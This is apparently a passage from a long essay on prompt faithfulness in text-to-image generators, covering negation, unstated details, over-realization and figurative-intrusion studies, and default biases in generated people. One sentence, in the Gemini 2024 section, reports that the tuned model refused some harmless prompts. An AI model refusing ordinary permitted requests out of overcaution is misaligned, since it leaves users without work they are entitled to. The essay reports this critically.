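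The practice view doesn't explain every case. If the instruction is "there is no dog in the room", an illustrator, a photo librarian and a person who has never ordered a picture would all say that a dog on the boss's carpet breaks it. They don't need a shared trade to agree, because they all know what the words mean. The practice view is most convincing about which relation an order calls for and which unstated terms it includes. For the terms the customer states, the truth view usually gives the simpler explanation.

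### What an illustrator could send back

If the prompt about the boss, the letter and the dog is an ordinary order for an illustration, the plain image satisfies it. Customers who don't mention a character's age or clothes expect the illustrator to choose them.

The framed-dog image does worse on this view than on the truth view. An illustrator is free to hang something on the wall, but the customer mentioned dogs only to keep one out, so a spaniel is a strange choice. Most customers would probably send the picture back, and most illustrators would see why without hearing about a frightened child. Replying that the dog is only in a photograph wouldn't help. Veronese made much the same defense when he said his buffoons were outside the place of the supper, and it didn't help him. But for researchers testing whether a generator understands negation, the image should pass, because their task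 calls for a literal reading.

The turned letter is a mistake in a realistic illustration, but it could be correct in a comic whose readers expect letters to face them, even if the person who typed the prompt had never thought about that convention.

The white sheet is useless to someone who ordered an illustration. But Hutchinson and colleagues' sketch of a classification of tasks involving text and images has room for one they call "optical character generation", which means making images of texts. The white sheet would be the right output for that task, and the picture of the woman in the gray suit would be wrong.

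## When an added or missing detail violates the instruction

Under all four views, the boss can wear a gray suit that nobody mentioned, but a dog on her carpet breaks the instruction. The views differ on the photograph of a spaniel and the letter that faces the wrong way, partly because users leave details out of prompts for different reasons, so unmentioned details don't all have the same status.

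### Four classes of detail

Every scene that fits the prompt includes all the required details and none of the excluded ones. Open details appear in only some of these scenes, and the user has left the choice to whoever or whatever makes the picture. The wording also allows implied details to vary, but people who understand the prompt treat them as settled.

The prompt about the boss requires a boss, a desk, a letter and an act of reading, and it excludes a dog in the room. It leaves the boss's age and the weather open. It implies enough light to read by but doesn't strictly require it, since a blind boss could read a Braille letter in the dark.

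One way to tell open details from implied ones is to ask which users would have to mention the detail to get what they want. A user who wants a blue suit has to mention the color, and so does a user who wants a gray one, so the color is open. But for "a monkey cutting a cake", an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, a user who expects a knife can leave it out of the prompt, while a user who wants the monkey to use a ruler has to mention the ruler. A prompt that names no tool therefore implies a knife or something like it. Prompts can also imply that something is absent. A wedding prompt, for example, implies that the guests are not naked unless it says otherwise.

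Truth alone doesn't separate implied details from open ones, because the words are just as true of a monkey with a ruler.

### Exact compliance and additions

In 2018 the philosopher Kit Fine proposed a theory of commands based on which actions comply with them, whereas most theories of meaning consider which possible worlds fit a sentence. Fine requires compliance to be exact, so every part of the action must be relevant to the command. Elgin's *Compliance and Conjunction* illustrates this with the order to shut the door. Shutting the door and opening the window does not comply exactly, although one part of that action, shutting the door, does.

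Exact compliance with a complex command depends on compliance with its parts. Let *b* ⊔ *c* be the action made up of *b* and *c*. Then:

- *a* complies with "A and B" if *a* = *b* ⊔ *c*, where *b* complies with A and *c* complies with B.
- *a* complies with "A or B" if it complies with A or complies with B.
- *a* complies with "not A" if it contravenes A.

A natural way to allow for additions is to say that an action complies loosely when some part of it complies exactly. Suppose a generator draws the boss, the desk and the letter, and adds a vase of tulips on the windowsill. Someone could paint out the tulips and keep everything the user requested, so the image complies loosely, and the tulips are an addition like the opened window.

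Many additions can't be painted out. Nobody can remove the boss's posture and build from a picture and leave only a boss.

Elgin describes a similar problem for Fine's theory. Jill tells Jack to fill a beaker with red liquid. There is no red jug, but a button fills one beaker with red liquid and half-fills another with blue. When Jack presses it, he obviously does what Jill told him to do, but his action doesn't exactly comply, because the blue liquid is irrelevant to her command. No part of his action exactly complies either, since pressing the button doesn't divide into a red part and a blue part. Elgin concludes that any theory based on exact compliance will struggle with such cases.

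A picture of a boss has to show the boss in some posture, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Every picture therefore adds details to its prompt, however careful its maker is.

Someone could defend Fine by treating these additions as choices about how to comply. Aloni and Ciardelli (2011), in *A Semantics for Imperatives*, discuss commands such as "Take any card!", which people naturally understand as offering a choice. If someone takes the seven of clubs, taking the seven is how they complied, not something they did in addition to taking a card. Drawing a boss who leans forward could also be one way of drawing a boss. This seems right for posture and age, but it doesn't cover the half-beaker of blue, which isn't a way of filling another beaker with red, or the window behind the boss, which isn't a way of drawing a boss.

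Added details affect exclusions differently from requests to include something. If an image shows a boss reading, adding tulips doesn't change that unless they hide her. But an exclusion applies to the whole picture, so any addition might break it. An image with a poodle in its right half violates "no dog" even if its left half has no dog. Many ordinary requests contain an exclusion of this kind. A user who asks for three dice normally wants no fourth die, so a picture of four dice normally fails the request even though part of it shows three.

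### What silence permits

In *Presumptive Meanings* (2000), the linguist Stephen Levinson describes three rules of thumb listeners use to infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. Roughly, they assume that what the speaker doesn't say isn't the case, that a simple description means a typical example, and that an unusual description means an unusual situation.

The rule about what speakers don't say explains why four dice would violate the instruction, because a user who wanted four would have written "four". Levinson restricts the rule to obvious alternatives, such as the next number up. Without that restriction, any prompt that didn't mention a floor would exclude floors. The rule about simple descriptions explains why most added details are acceptable. "A woman eating breakfast" permits a table, a chair and toast, because breakfasts often include them. If someone writes "a woman transferring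 food from a plate to her mouth", they probably don't want an ordinary breakfast scene, even though the words fit one.

Readers of fiction also have to fill in what a text leaves out. In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), the philosopher David Lewis points out that Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. The stories never mention this, but a map of London shows that Baker Street is closer to Paddington. Lewis first proposes that readers should keep the world of a story as much like the real one as the text allows. Kendall Walton calls this the Reality Principle in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). He contrasts it with the Mutual Belief Principle, under which readers fill the gaps with what people in the author's community took to be true.

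The two principles can lead to different conclusions. In one Holmes story, a snake climbs a bell rope and kills someone. Lewis cites a critic who pointed out that this species can't climb ropes and inferred that Holmes hadn't solved the case. The inference is correct under the Reality Principle, but few readers would accept it.

Real Vikings didn't wear horned helmets, but many people think they did. A parent who asks for "a Viking" for a party invitation may think a plain helmet is a mistake, while for a museum curator who types the same words, the horns are the mistake. Neither popular expectation nor historical accuracy is the right standard for every prompt, and choosing between them requires knowing something about the user or the purpose of the picture.

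When an instruction leaves a detail unspecified, the system may draw the typical case but doesn't have to. If the user asks for a boss without specifying the boss's sex, either a man or a woman satisfies the instruction. Whether the system may draw a man every time is a question about its whole output. An unmentioned detail is required only when the instruction implies it, as cutting a cake implies a knife.

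A detail also isn't permitted just because it is compatible with the prompt's words. Elgin notes that "Raise one hand" may be logically equivalent to "Raise one or both hands", yet someone who raises both has exactly complied only with the longer command. Similarly, "A boss reads a letter" is true in the same scenes as "A boss reads a letter, and the office either is or isn't on fire", but only the longer prompt includes a fire as an option. Because *D*(*y*) is the same for both prompts, the truth view can't explain why only the user who wrote the shorter one should be surprised to see a fire.

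### The cat with a human hand

In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office published a report on whether writing prompts can make someone the author of a generated image. To show how much a prompt leaves to the system, the Office gave Google's Gemini a detailed request for a picture of a cat. Its comparison of the prompt with the image comes to this:

| Status | Details |
|---|---|
| Fixed by the prompt | A cat with glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe; fog, wet and storm; detailed wood; bright, soft light; a centered medium shot; the look of a professional photograph |
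| Left open | The cat's breed, coloring, size, pose, face and expression, and any clothes under the robe |
| Requested but missing | The highly detailed wooden surroundings |
| Added | A human hand holding the newspaper |

Some parts of the prompt are less definite than others. The word "wood" appears in a list of photographic terms, with no indication of what should be wooden. The Office took it to describe the setting, but a user might have accepted a wooden pipe. The prompt also includes both "4k" and "8k", which are different resolutions and can't both literally describe the finished image. People usually add these terms to encourage a sharp, expensive-looking picture, so the practice view explains them better than the truth view.

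The Office rightly calls the hand "incongruous", but it is harder to explain why the hand violates the instruction. The instruction doesn't exclude hands, and it even suggests that something must hold the newspaper up, which the hand does. On a literal version of the truth view, the image satisfies the instruction in this respect.

The Reality Principle explains this better. The prompt departs from reality by having a cat read and smoke, but that is no reason to change anything else. If the hand is the cat's, the image changes the cat's anatomy without an instruction to do so. If it belongs to someone outside the frame, the image adds a person the scene doesn't need. Human hands on a cat might be acceptable in a children's book, but this prompt specified a realistic photograph.

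When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat in a stormy setting. It concluded that prompts alone don't currently give users enough control to make them authors of the output. The details the prompt left open matter as much to the question of authorship as the missing wood and the extra hand, because the system determined all of them. The open details matter much less for judging whether the image satisfies the request, so the cat's breed isn't evidence that the system failed to follow the prompt.

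### Pictures and the word "not"

A sentence can mention a dog in order to deny that one is present, but pictures have no general way of doing this. The communication scholar Sol Worth summed up the point in the title of a 1975 essay, "Pictures Can't Say Ain't". Adding marks to a picture of a dog can hide or change the dog, but can't turn the result into a picture of the dog's absence. A red bar across a drawing of a dog on a park gate means "no dogs" only to people who have learned the convention, and anyone else would see a dog behind a bar.

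Leaving the dog out doesn't express a denial either, because nothing in the picture singles out the dog. The same picture of an office also leaves out a harp and a fire engine.

A picture can still comply with "no dog", because complying with an instruction doesn't require repeating it. A waiter who takes an order for coffee without sugar only has to bring coffee with no sugar in it. Fine's rule for "not" gives the same result. Finishing a picture of an office with no dog contravenes the command to draw a dog, so it complies with the command not to draw one.

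Sometimes the user wants viewers to notice that something is missing. Jean-Paul Sartre described looking for his friend Pierre in a café and being struck by his absence. If a user asks for a family's kitchen the day after their dog died, an empty basket and a lead by the door might have a similar effect. These objects would be odd additions to the boss's office, where the user only wants the dog left out. The word "no" can therefore require two different kinds of picture, and viewers of the kitchen still have to infer the dog's absence from the objects shown.

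### Things a prompt names but doesn't ask to see

A prompt can name something that the image shouldn't simply show, and negation isn't the only reason. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) study what they call over-realization, in which an image shows something the prompt names in a way the prompt doesn't call for. According to the paper, image generators depict everything that a prompt mentions.

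The study uses the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces. On this theory, some expressions open a separate space beside the main scene, for example to hold what a character imagines. A generator should draw the main scene without letting things leak into it from the other spaces. Huang and colleagues assembled 698 prompts in four families:

- Existence-canceling prompts (200) use a negation, as in a request for a bathroom with no horse anywhere in the scene.
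- Mental-state prompts (75) mention something that a character believes, remembers or imagines, such as a dead friend whom a woman imagines arriving on the next train.
- Figurative prompts (237) mention something only as a comparison, as in "The coach is as fierce as a tiger."
- Perspectival prompts (186) mention something that may be out of view, such as a message on the side of a whiteboard that a man is holding against his chest.

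They sort the resulting images into four outcomes, which the prompt about the coach illustrates. If the coach has a tiger's head, the over-realization is *disruptive*, because the picture no longer makes sense as the requested scene. If a tiger appears on the team's emblem, the over-realization is *silent*, because the picture still makes sense. A poster with a tiger looming behind the coach is an *integrated* realization, because viewers understand the tiger as a comment on his character. If there is no tiger and the coach just looks fierce, the realization is *withheld*. Integrated and withheld realizations both count as correct.

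Claude Opus 5 labeled images from eight generators by answering yes/no questions. Three generators were closed (GPT-Image-1.5, Ideogram 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image), and five had publicly released weights (FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image, OmniGen2 and two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5). The overall over-realization rate ranged from 41% for Ideogram to 73% for Qwen-Image. The table shows the lowest and highest rates in each group, and its last column shows the average for all eight systems on a separate set of prompts from real users.

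| Family | Closed systems | Open systems | Real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence-canceling | 2–12% | 34–64% | 60% |
| Mental-state | 53–61% | 73–89% | 51% |
| Figurative | 32–51% | 39–62% | 28% |
| Perspectival | 69–95% | 75–89% | 80% |

Coincidence explains few of these cases. When Huang and colleagues replaced the named thing with a blank, that thing appeared in at most 9% of the images for any system and family. Counting only disruptive cases makes a bigger difference. With the families weighted in the same way, the overall range drops from 41–73% to about 25–53%. Figurative prompts account for much of this drop, because most of their errors are silent.

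For the mental-state, figurative and perspectival families, people wrote prompts, generated three images from each with Gemini, and kept a prompt only if at least one image over-realized its target. This is a sensible way to build a difficult test, but it makes high rates likely, so these rates don't measure how often image generators fail on ordinary prompts.

The prompts from real users avoid this problem because Huang and colleagues chose them by wording alone. Only 202 of 10,000 randomly drawn prompts belonged to any of the four families. Of those, 11 were mental-state or perspectival, so the researchers searched for another 195 of these two kinds. On the combined set, every system still made errors in every family. One of the researchers relabeled 202 of the images without seeing the automatic labels. Adjusting for the differences between the two sets of labels lowered the rates to 51%,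 42%, 26% and 68%, in the order of the table.

Negations written by real users were harder for the closed systems than those written from templates. Users mostly ruled out a feature of the subject, as in "faceless" or "without laces", and even the best system over-realized 28% of these prompts. The closed systems' low rates in the table therefore reflect an easy kind of negation, in which the system only has to leave an object out of the scene.

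### Dropping the word

Prompt rewriting can reduce over-realization, but how much it helps depends mainly on whether the rewriter removes the mention of the thing that shouldn't appear. Huang and colleagues ran the prompts through two rewriters, one made for Qwen-Image and one from Ideogram, and gave the rewritten prompts to the five open generators. The thing wrongly appeared in 2% of images when the rewritten prompt no longer mentioned it, 38% when the prompt explicitly excluded it, 60% when the prompt only kept the mention, and 84% when the prompt described it as visible.

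Ideogram's rewriter dropped the excluded thing from 95% of the existence-canceling prompts. Qwen's rewriter nearly always kept it and stated that it was absent, which raised Qwen-Image's error rate on these prompts from 64% to 81%. So a rewritten prompt can paraphrase the user's words accurately and still make the image worse. Neither rewriter helped much with perspectival prompts. Both described the hidden thing as visible in about half of them.

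Huang and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompts saying that the named thing should not appear. With GPT-Image-1.5, this reduced its appearances from 89% to 14% of images for mental-state prompts, and from 57% to 8% for figurative ones. With the open systems, the rate barely changed for mental-state prompts (86% to 85%) and rose from 54% to 66% for figurative ones. GPT-Image-1.5 can evidently leave out a tiger when told to, but it often fails to infer from "as fierce as a tiger" that it should.

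To find out what goes wrong inside the open systems, the researchers measured attention, the weights that control how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the image. They compared each prompt, which mentions something that should not appear in the image, with a version that requests it. For example, they changed "His vest is as green as a cucumber" to "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber". In three generators, the words for the unwanted item received 83% to 90% as much attention in the original prompt as in the changed version. The words that should have kept it out of the image, such as "no", "imagines" and "like", received only 60% to 76% as much attention as ordinary words.

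In FLUX.1-dev, the over-realization rate also rose with the target's share of attention, from 44% where the share was lowest to 77% where it was highest. This correlation doesn't prove that attention causes the errors, but it fits the results on rewriting, since a word that isn't in the prompt can't receive attention.

The text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, usually preserves the distinction. For negations, mental states and comparisons, a simple classifier could identify from the encoder's output whether the thing was really requested, with 81% to 100% accuracy. For perspectival prompts, its accuracy was only 53% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The generator therefore seems to receive but not use the information that the cucumber is only a comparison. The information that a message is out of view may never reach the generator.

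Training data may contribute to the perspectival errors. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that portraits usually show the sitter's face, but the descriptions used to train generators rarely mention this. A model trained on such examples could easily learn to turn people toward the camera even when the scene calls for them to face elsewhere. In one of Huang and colleagues' images, a distracted student at a lecture faces the viewer instead of the lecturer.

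### Comparisons in four languages

Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) focus on figurative language in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*. In "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", the tiger is the vehicle, the thing the coach is compared to. When an image shows the vehicle as an object of its own, they call the error "figurative vehicle intrusion". For instance, an Arabic sentence compares a sunset to wine, and the generated image puts a glass of wine in the foreground.

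They collected 1,930 sentences in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic, and tested five closed systems on a representative tenth of them. GPT-5.5 graded each image from 0 to 3 on whether it kept the tenor, avoided the vehicle, formed a coherent scene and conveyed the figurative meaning. Only 33.6% of images got full marks for avoiding the vehicle, and 57.9% scored 0 or 1, whereas more than 70% got full marks on each of the other three criteria. The vehicle intruded into images in all four languages.

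Newer systems were hardly better at this. DALL-E 2 (2022) got full marks for avoiding the vehicle on 32.3% of its images, and GPT-Image-2 (2026) did so on 33.2%.

These results make it less likely that the figurative errors in the other study come only from selecting hard prompts, because Ma and colleagues did not require a sentence to have caused a failure. But their grading is strict in a different way, because the grader had to count recognizable icons and symbolic motifs as objects. An image with a tiger on a team emblem would therefore lose marks. Ma and colleagues also instructed the generators to produce a coherent scene and not a poster, which discouraged the kind of composition that Huang and colleagues accept as integrated. In a check on 30 images, the grader's overall scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the average ratings of 12 people, but those people used the same scoring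 rules.

Ma and colleagues also tested a remedy. A language model identified the comparison, specified the subject to show and the vehicle to leave out, and suggested conveying the likeness through color, light or shape. The sunset then became crimson and the glass disappeared. Averaged over the five systems, the score for avoiding the vehicle rose by 1.08 points out of 3. A general warning not to interpret figurative language too literally, which left the generator to work out which words were figurative, had almost no effect (−0.04). This difference is consistent with GPT-Image-1.5's ability to leave something out when the prompt names it.

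### Verdicts and disputed cases

The truth view easily explains why the horse in the bathroom is wrong, because the prompt is false of a bathroom with a horse in it. It works much less well for comparisons and beliefs. A coach with a tiger's head could well be as fierce as a tiger, and "Maya believing that there is a tiger on the ridge" is true whether or not the tiger is there. Levinson's rules explain why these images are still wrong. A user who wanted a real tiger on the ridge could have asked for one, so writing "believing" suggests that there isn't one. Intention and practice both support this interpretation, since people normally mean and understand such sentences this way.

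The silent tiger on the emblem is harder to call a violation. The prompt doesn't exclude it, and viewers see a coach whose team has a tiger for its badge. Huang and colleagues count it as an over-realization because the tiger wouldn't have appeared if the prompt hadn't mentioned one. But another generator could produce the same image from a prompt that calls the coach fierce without mentioning a tiger, and then the emblem would be a coincidence. Viewers can't tell the two cases apart from the image alone. The emblem may show that the system misunderstood the comparison, but the image can still satisfy the request. Huang and colleagues partly allow for this by treating silent cases as warnings and disruptive ones as errors.

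The perspectival results depend on assumptions that a user might not share. One prompt is for a closed cookie jar containing gingerbread men. The automatic grader's questions treat a transparent container as disruptive, yet a glass jar can be closed and full of gingerbread men. On the truth view, the prompt leaves the jar's material open, so choosing glass is ordinary filling in. The grader was also less reliable here. Its agreement with human labels on whether perspectival images were over-realized was 0.60, compared with 0.79 between two human annotators (1 would be perfect agreement).

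Another prompt describes Tom reading a letter from his mother that says "I miss you". Gemini turned the page to face the camera, like the boss's letter, and the study counts this as disruptive. But the user supplied the words and may want viewers to read them. Walton warns against asking "silly questions" about pictures, such as why everyone in Leonardo's *Last Supper* sits on the same side of the table. They sit there so that viewers can see their faces, and the letter may face the camera for a similar reason. As with the boss's letter, this would excuse its position in a comic, but in a realistic image, a view over Tom's shoulder would let both him and the viewer read it.

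Annotators also disagree about photographs of absent animals. For a prompt about a woman wondering what her cat is doing at her parents' house, one generator put a framed picture of the cat on the counter. One annotator considered this a good way to show an absent cat, and another thought the cat didn't belong in the image. For prompts with a negation, though, the grader checks only whether the excluded thing appears anywhere in the image. The image with a picture of a spaniel on the boss's wall would therefore fail, even though there is no dog in the room.

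The two annotators gave incompatible labels to 588 of 2,841 images. For 266 of them, one annotator called the image over-realized and the other called it correct. More annotators would show how widespread each opinion is, but they would still be interpreting somebody else's prompts.

Better evidence would come from people who want pictures for their own purposes. Researchers could settle what these users mean by asking them, before they see any images, whether a legible letter or a photograph of the cat would be acceptable. Researchers could also give the same prompts to professional illustrators to find out what is normally allowed when someone orders a picture. Neither study did either of these things, so nobody knows how often a person asked for a picture of a coach as fierce as a tiger would have put a tiger on the coach's cap.

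## Whether faithfulness belongs to one image or to a system's whole output

An image of a white male boss of about fifty satisfies the prompt "a boss", because the prompt doesn't specify race, sex or age. If a system makes a thousand images from that prompt and all of them show such a man, each image still satisfies it. Most people would think something had gone wrong, but they disagree about whether the system failed to follow the instruction.

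The example exaggerates only a little. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial systems with four prompts that gave almost no detail about the subject: "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", each followed by "photorealistic". Each system made 400 images per prompt, and software classified the faces. It labeled 95.9% of the people from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as white and 93.7% as women. For OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, it labeled 96.9% as white and 70.6% as men. It found no Black or Asian people in the 1,600 images from Google's model.

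A default is the value a system tends to give to an attribute that the prompt doesn't mention. Defaults can depend on wording that makes no difference to the request. With "a human being" in the prompt, 99.2% of the people OpenAI's model generated were men, but with "someone", 72.5% were women.

### One boss at a time

Everyone agrees that, in one sense, a system is more faithful if more of its images satisfy their prompts. The system that draws only male bosses gets a perfect score by this measure. The dispute is about whether the measure leaves out anything that matters to faithfulness.

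Some people think faithfulness is a property of single images. Suppose two systems are asked for a picture of a boss and produce the same image of a man, pixel for pixel. One system draws bosses as men half the time and the other always does. If faithfulness depended on the rest of a system's output, one copy could satisfy the prompt while the other didn't, even though a user who wanted one picture would get the same thing from either system.

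Leaving a choice open also doesn't require anyone to vary it. Someone who hears "Take any card!" and takes the seven of clubs has obeyed, even if they take the seven every time they play. On this view, a system's skewed output may be unfair or boring, but the skew doesn't make it unfaithful.

### A requirement nobody made

The other side holds that a system that always fills an open detail in the same way has added a requirement. The prompt "a boss" leaves the boss's sex open, but the all-male system responds to it as it would to "a male boss". In probability notation, *p*(*x* | "a boss") is nearly the same as *p*(*x* | "a male boss").

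This argument is strengthened by the test that separates open details from implied ones, which is based on who has to mention a detail to get what they want. If the boss's sex were open, users who wanted a man would have to say so, and so would users who wanted a woman. With the all-male system, only those who want a woman do. The system treats the boss's sex as if the word "boss" implied it, in the way that cutting a cake implies a knife.

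Some defaults are harder to notice than this one. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators with prompts that named a person's sex, occupation, or racial or national group but never mentioned looks. For the study, 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of a sample of the faces and of photographs of real people from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

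Unlike a requirement, a default gives way when the user asks for something else. If the system draws a woman whenever someone types "a female boss", it never required bosses to be men, so "presumption" seems a better word than "requirement". But users can only override a default they notice. Hardly anyone would think to type "a retail worker of ordinary looks", and a user who sees only one image can't tell a default from a coincidence.

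Defaults can also do harm without violating anyone's instruction. In an experiment by Alvero and colleagues with 570 participants, people who had seen job candidates with highly attractive generated faces then rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy. That is a good reason to change the defaults, but it would be equally good if every image had satisfied its prompt, so evidence of harm doesn't help decide between the two sides.

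The disagreement matters less when someone orders several pictures. A publisher who asks an illustrator for twenty pictures of bosses for a training manual would probably reject twenty pictures of the same man. The publisher ordered a set, so judging the set is consistent with the view that satisfaction concerns whatever the user ordered. The case is harder when twenty users each order one picture of a boss and never see one another's pictures.

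### Round cookies and wooden tables

Researchers find a system's defaults by generating many images from the same prompt, labeling an attribute in each, and measuring how often each label occurs, because one image isn't enough to identify a default.

In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) did this for 100 everyday concepts and 12 models with publicly released weights. For each concept, a language model wrote three prompts that set it in a familiar situation and three in a strange one, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater". Each model made 100 images per prompt. GPT-4o then answered questions about the images, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?" In a check on 1,000 images, its answers matched the majority of three human raters 90.2% of the time.

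GRADE summarizes the answers with normalized entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log₂ *P*(*v*) / log₂ *n*

Here *P*(*v*) is the share of images with value *v*, and *n* is the number of possible values. The result is 0 if every image has the same value and 1 if all the values are equally common. The most varied models averaged 0.64, and FLUX.1-dev averaged 0.47. In 39% to 56% of the combinations of concept and attribute, depending on the model, at least 80% of the images had the same value. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round.

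The models seem to learn these tendencies from captions that omit obvious details. People who caption a picture of a banana rarely mention that it is yellow, so a model learns to associate the word "banana" with yellow bananas. When Rassin and colleagues gave three of the models captions from their own training data, the generated images had a mix of attributes close to that of the original pictures.

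They also found that models which left out the requested object more often tended to have more varied output. This suggests that satisfying single prompts and varying the details they leave open are different abilities, as the first side would expect. But with only 12 models, it doesn't show that better prompt following causes less varied output.

Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, distinguish what a model does by default from what it can do on request. Their "Does-It" score measures how balanced the attributes are when the prompt doesn't mention them, while the "Can-It" score measures how well the model produces an attribute that the prompt names. The four models they tested nearly always drew a wooden table when the prompt didn't specify a material, but some could draw a glass one when asked.

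Sometimes the reverse happened. One model drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to do so when the prompt asked for them. An open-winged bird is acceptable if the prompt doesn't mention wings, but violates a prompt that asks for closed ones. The Can-It score therefore measures faithfulness in the ordinary sense, while the Does-It score measures the property in dispute.

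### Two models that draw different cars

Entropy measures how concentrated a model's choices are but not which choices it makes. A model that draws mostly gray cars can have the same entropy as one that draws mostly red cars. Comparing the two requires a distance between distributions.

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, use total variation for this purpose. They studied what happens when a developer replaces a slow generator with a faster one that makes images in fewer steps. If *P*(*k*) is the share of the slow model's images with color *k*, and *Q*(*k*) is the fast model's share, the total variation is:

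TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*k*) − *Q*(*k*)|

Suppose each model makes 100 images from the prompt "a photo of a car", with these invented results:

| Color | Slow model | Fast model | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 40 | 15 | 0.25 |
| White | 20 | 20 | 0.00 |
| Red | 20 | 50 | 0.30 |
| Blue | 20 | 15 | 0.05 |

The differences add up to 0.60, and half of that is 0.30, so 30 of the fast model's 100 cars would have to change color to match the slow model's mix. The formula halves the sum because each change would otherwise count twice, once for the color that loses a car and once for the color that gains it. Total variation ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no colors in common.

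Two batches of images from the same model will also differ a little by chance. Yin and colleagues estimated this chance distance by repeatedly drawing random samples from the slow model's results, and subtracted it from the raw distance. The correction makes a large difference when the shift is small. For the pair with the smallest shift, it reduced the distance from 0.204 to 0.054.

The August 2026 audit covered 14 pairs of models. Each model made 64 images from each of 192 prompts, which combined 48 objects with four simple phrases. A vision-language model assigned each object one of 11 colors or marked it as unclear. The adjusted color shifts ranged from 0.054 to 0.303, so the replacement with the largest shift changed the color of roughly 30 in every 100 objects beyond what chance would explain. Two fast versions of the generator SDXL drew fewer gray objects and more warm-colored ones,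 while a fast version of FLUX did the opposite.

When the prompt named a color, the shift fell by 73.8% to 89.7% in the five pairs the researchers tested this way. The models therefore disagreed mostly about colors the user had left open. This fits the first side's distinction between following an instruction and filling in details it leaves open, and Yin and colleagues themselves write that "no individual image is incorrect".

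To check the automatic labels, 15 people labeled 300 images, with three people judging each one. When the color was clear, the software's label matched the majority label about 91% of the time. A second check used 1,000 images from six pairs of models. Ranking the pairs by size of shift gave almost the same order with the human labels as with the software's (a correlation of 0.943), and the human labels also separated the four large shifts from the two small ones. With only six pairs, the plausible range for the correlation is wide (0.543 to 1).

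Scoring images individually misses most of this color shift. Changes in a standard score for how well images match their prompts explained less than 5% of the variation in the shift. The proposed remedy also works only on sets of images. It generates up to four times as many images as needed and, without altering any of them, keeps a selection whose colors match the slow model's mix. Human raters measured a color shift 10.3% to 35.1% smaller with this method.

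The audit measures change from the slow model's defaults, which aren't assumed to be ideal. A replacement could therefore pass perfectly by reproducing every stereotype of the original. In a smaller test with 32 occupations, one fast model showed a stronger gender skew than the model it replaced, two showed about the same skew, and one showed slightly less.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google tried to change a default in its image generator and ended up violating instructions. It added the ability to generate images of people to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and turned the feature off about three weeks later. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics had objected to images that inaccurately showed historical figures as people of color.

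Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained what had happened the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, he wrote, because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

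Raghavan's examples match the classes of detail fairly closely. The dog walker prompt leaves ethnicity open, "a Black teacher in a classroom" states it, and the context implies it in prompts about people in a particular culture or period. Google's rule was for open details, but the app also applied it where the context already implied ethnicity.

The historical cases differ in how much the prompt determines about appearance. A US executive order of July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) criticizes an AI model for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. "The Founding Fathers" refers to particular men, so an image of them as women is wrong about the individuals the user named. "A Viking" refers to a kind of person, and what the term implies about appearance comes from history and popular belief. A user could also want an invented pope for a novel set in 2300, which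 would leave much more open.

Both sides can agree that Gemini's images failed. The failure counts only against the view that a system should aim for variety in every attribute and every prompt. Even someone who thinks a faithful system must vary the details a prompt leaves open has to first determine which details those are.

Google brought back images of people later in 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, at first for some paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets, tests designed to provoke failures, and "clear product principles". It also says users can ask for changes if they don't like the first image. It doesn't explain what the system now does when a prompt doesn't specify a person's ethnicity.

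Balestri's figures for early 2026 suggest that little variety remained in at least one of Google's later models, since almost everyone it drew was a young white woman. But Balestri used the developer interface. The Gemini app could rewrite prompts or apply other rules before showing an image, so the figures don't show what the app's users received.

### Ambiguity in, diversity out

In 2022, Hutchinson and colleagues proposed "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out" as an alternative to making a single image as vague as its prompt. Under this approach, a system given an ambiguous or incomplete prompt should produce a set of images that together cover its possible interpretations. For "a boss", the set would show many different people.

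The proposal can be written in the notation of the truth view. A set of images *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ should meet two conditions:

- *C*(*x*ᵢ) ⊆ *D*(*y*) for every image, so that each one satisfies the prompt.
- *C*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *C*(*x*ₙ) should cover as much of the important variation in *D*(*y*) as possible.

Twenty pictures of a boss can show many more of the postures, ages and faces the prompt allows than one picture can, but no finite set can show them all.

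The first condition needs a qualification for prompts with two meanings. If a user types "bat", a set containing animals and baseball bats covers both readings and lets the user pick the right one, but some of its images are almost certainly wrong for that user. If the user types "a boss", every image in a varied set can be right, because the variety represents possibilities the prompt leaves open.

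Hutchinson and colleagues recognize that the policy is also incomplete, and they ask how to measure diversity in a socially appropriate way and which possibilities a set should represent. Covering the possibilities doesn't determine their proportions either. A set of twenty bosses covers both sexes whether it includes one woman or ten.

### Which mix is the right one?

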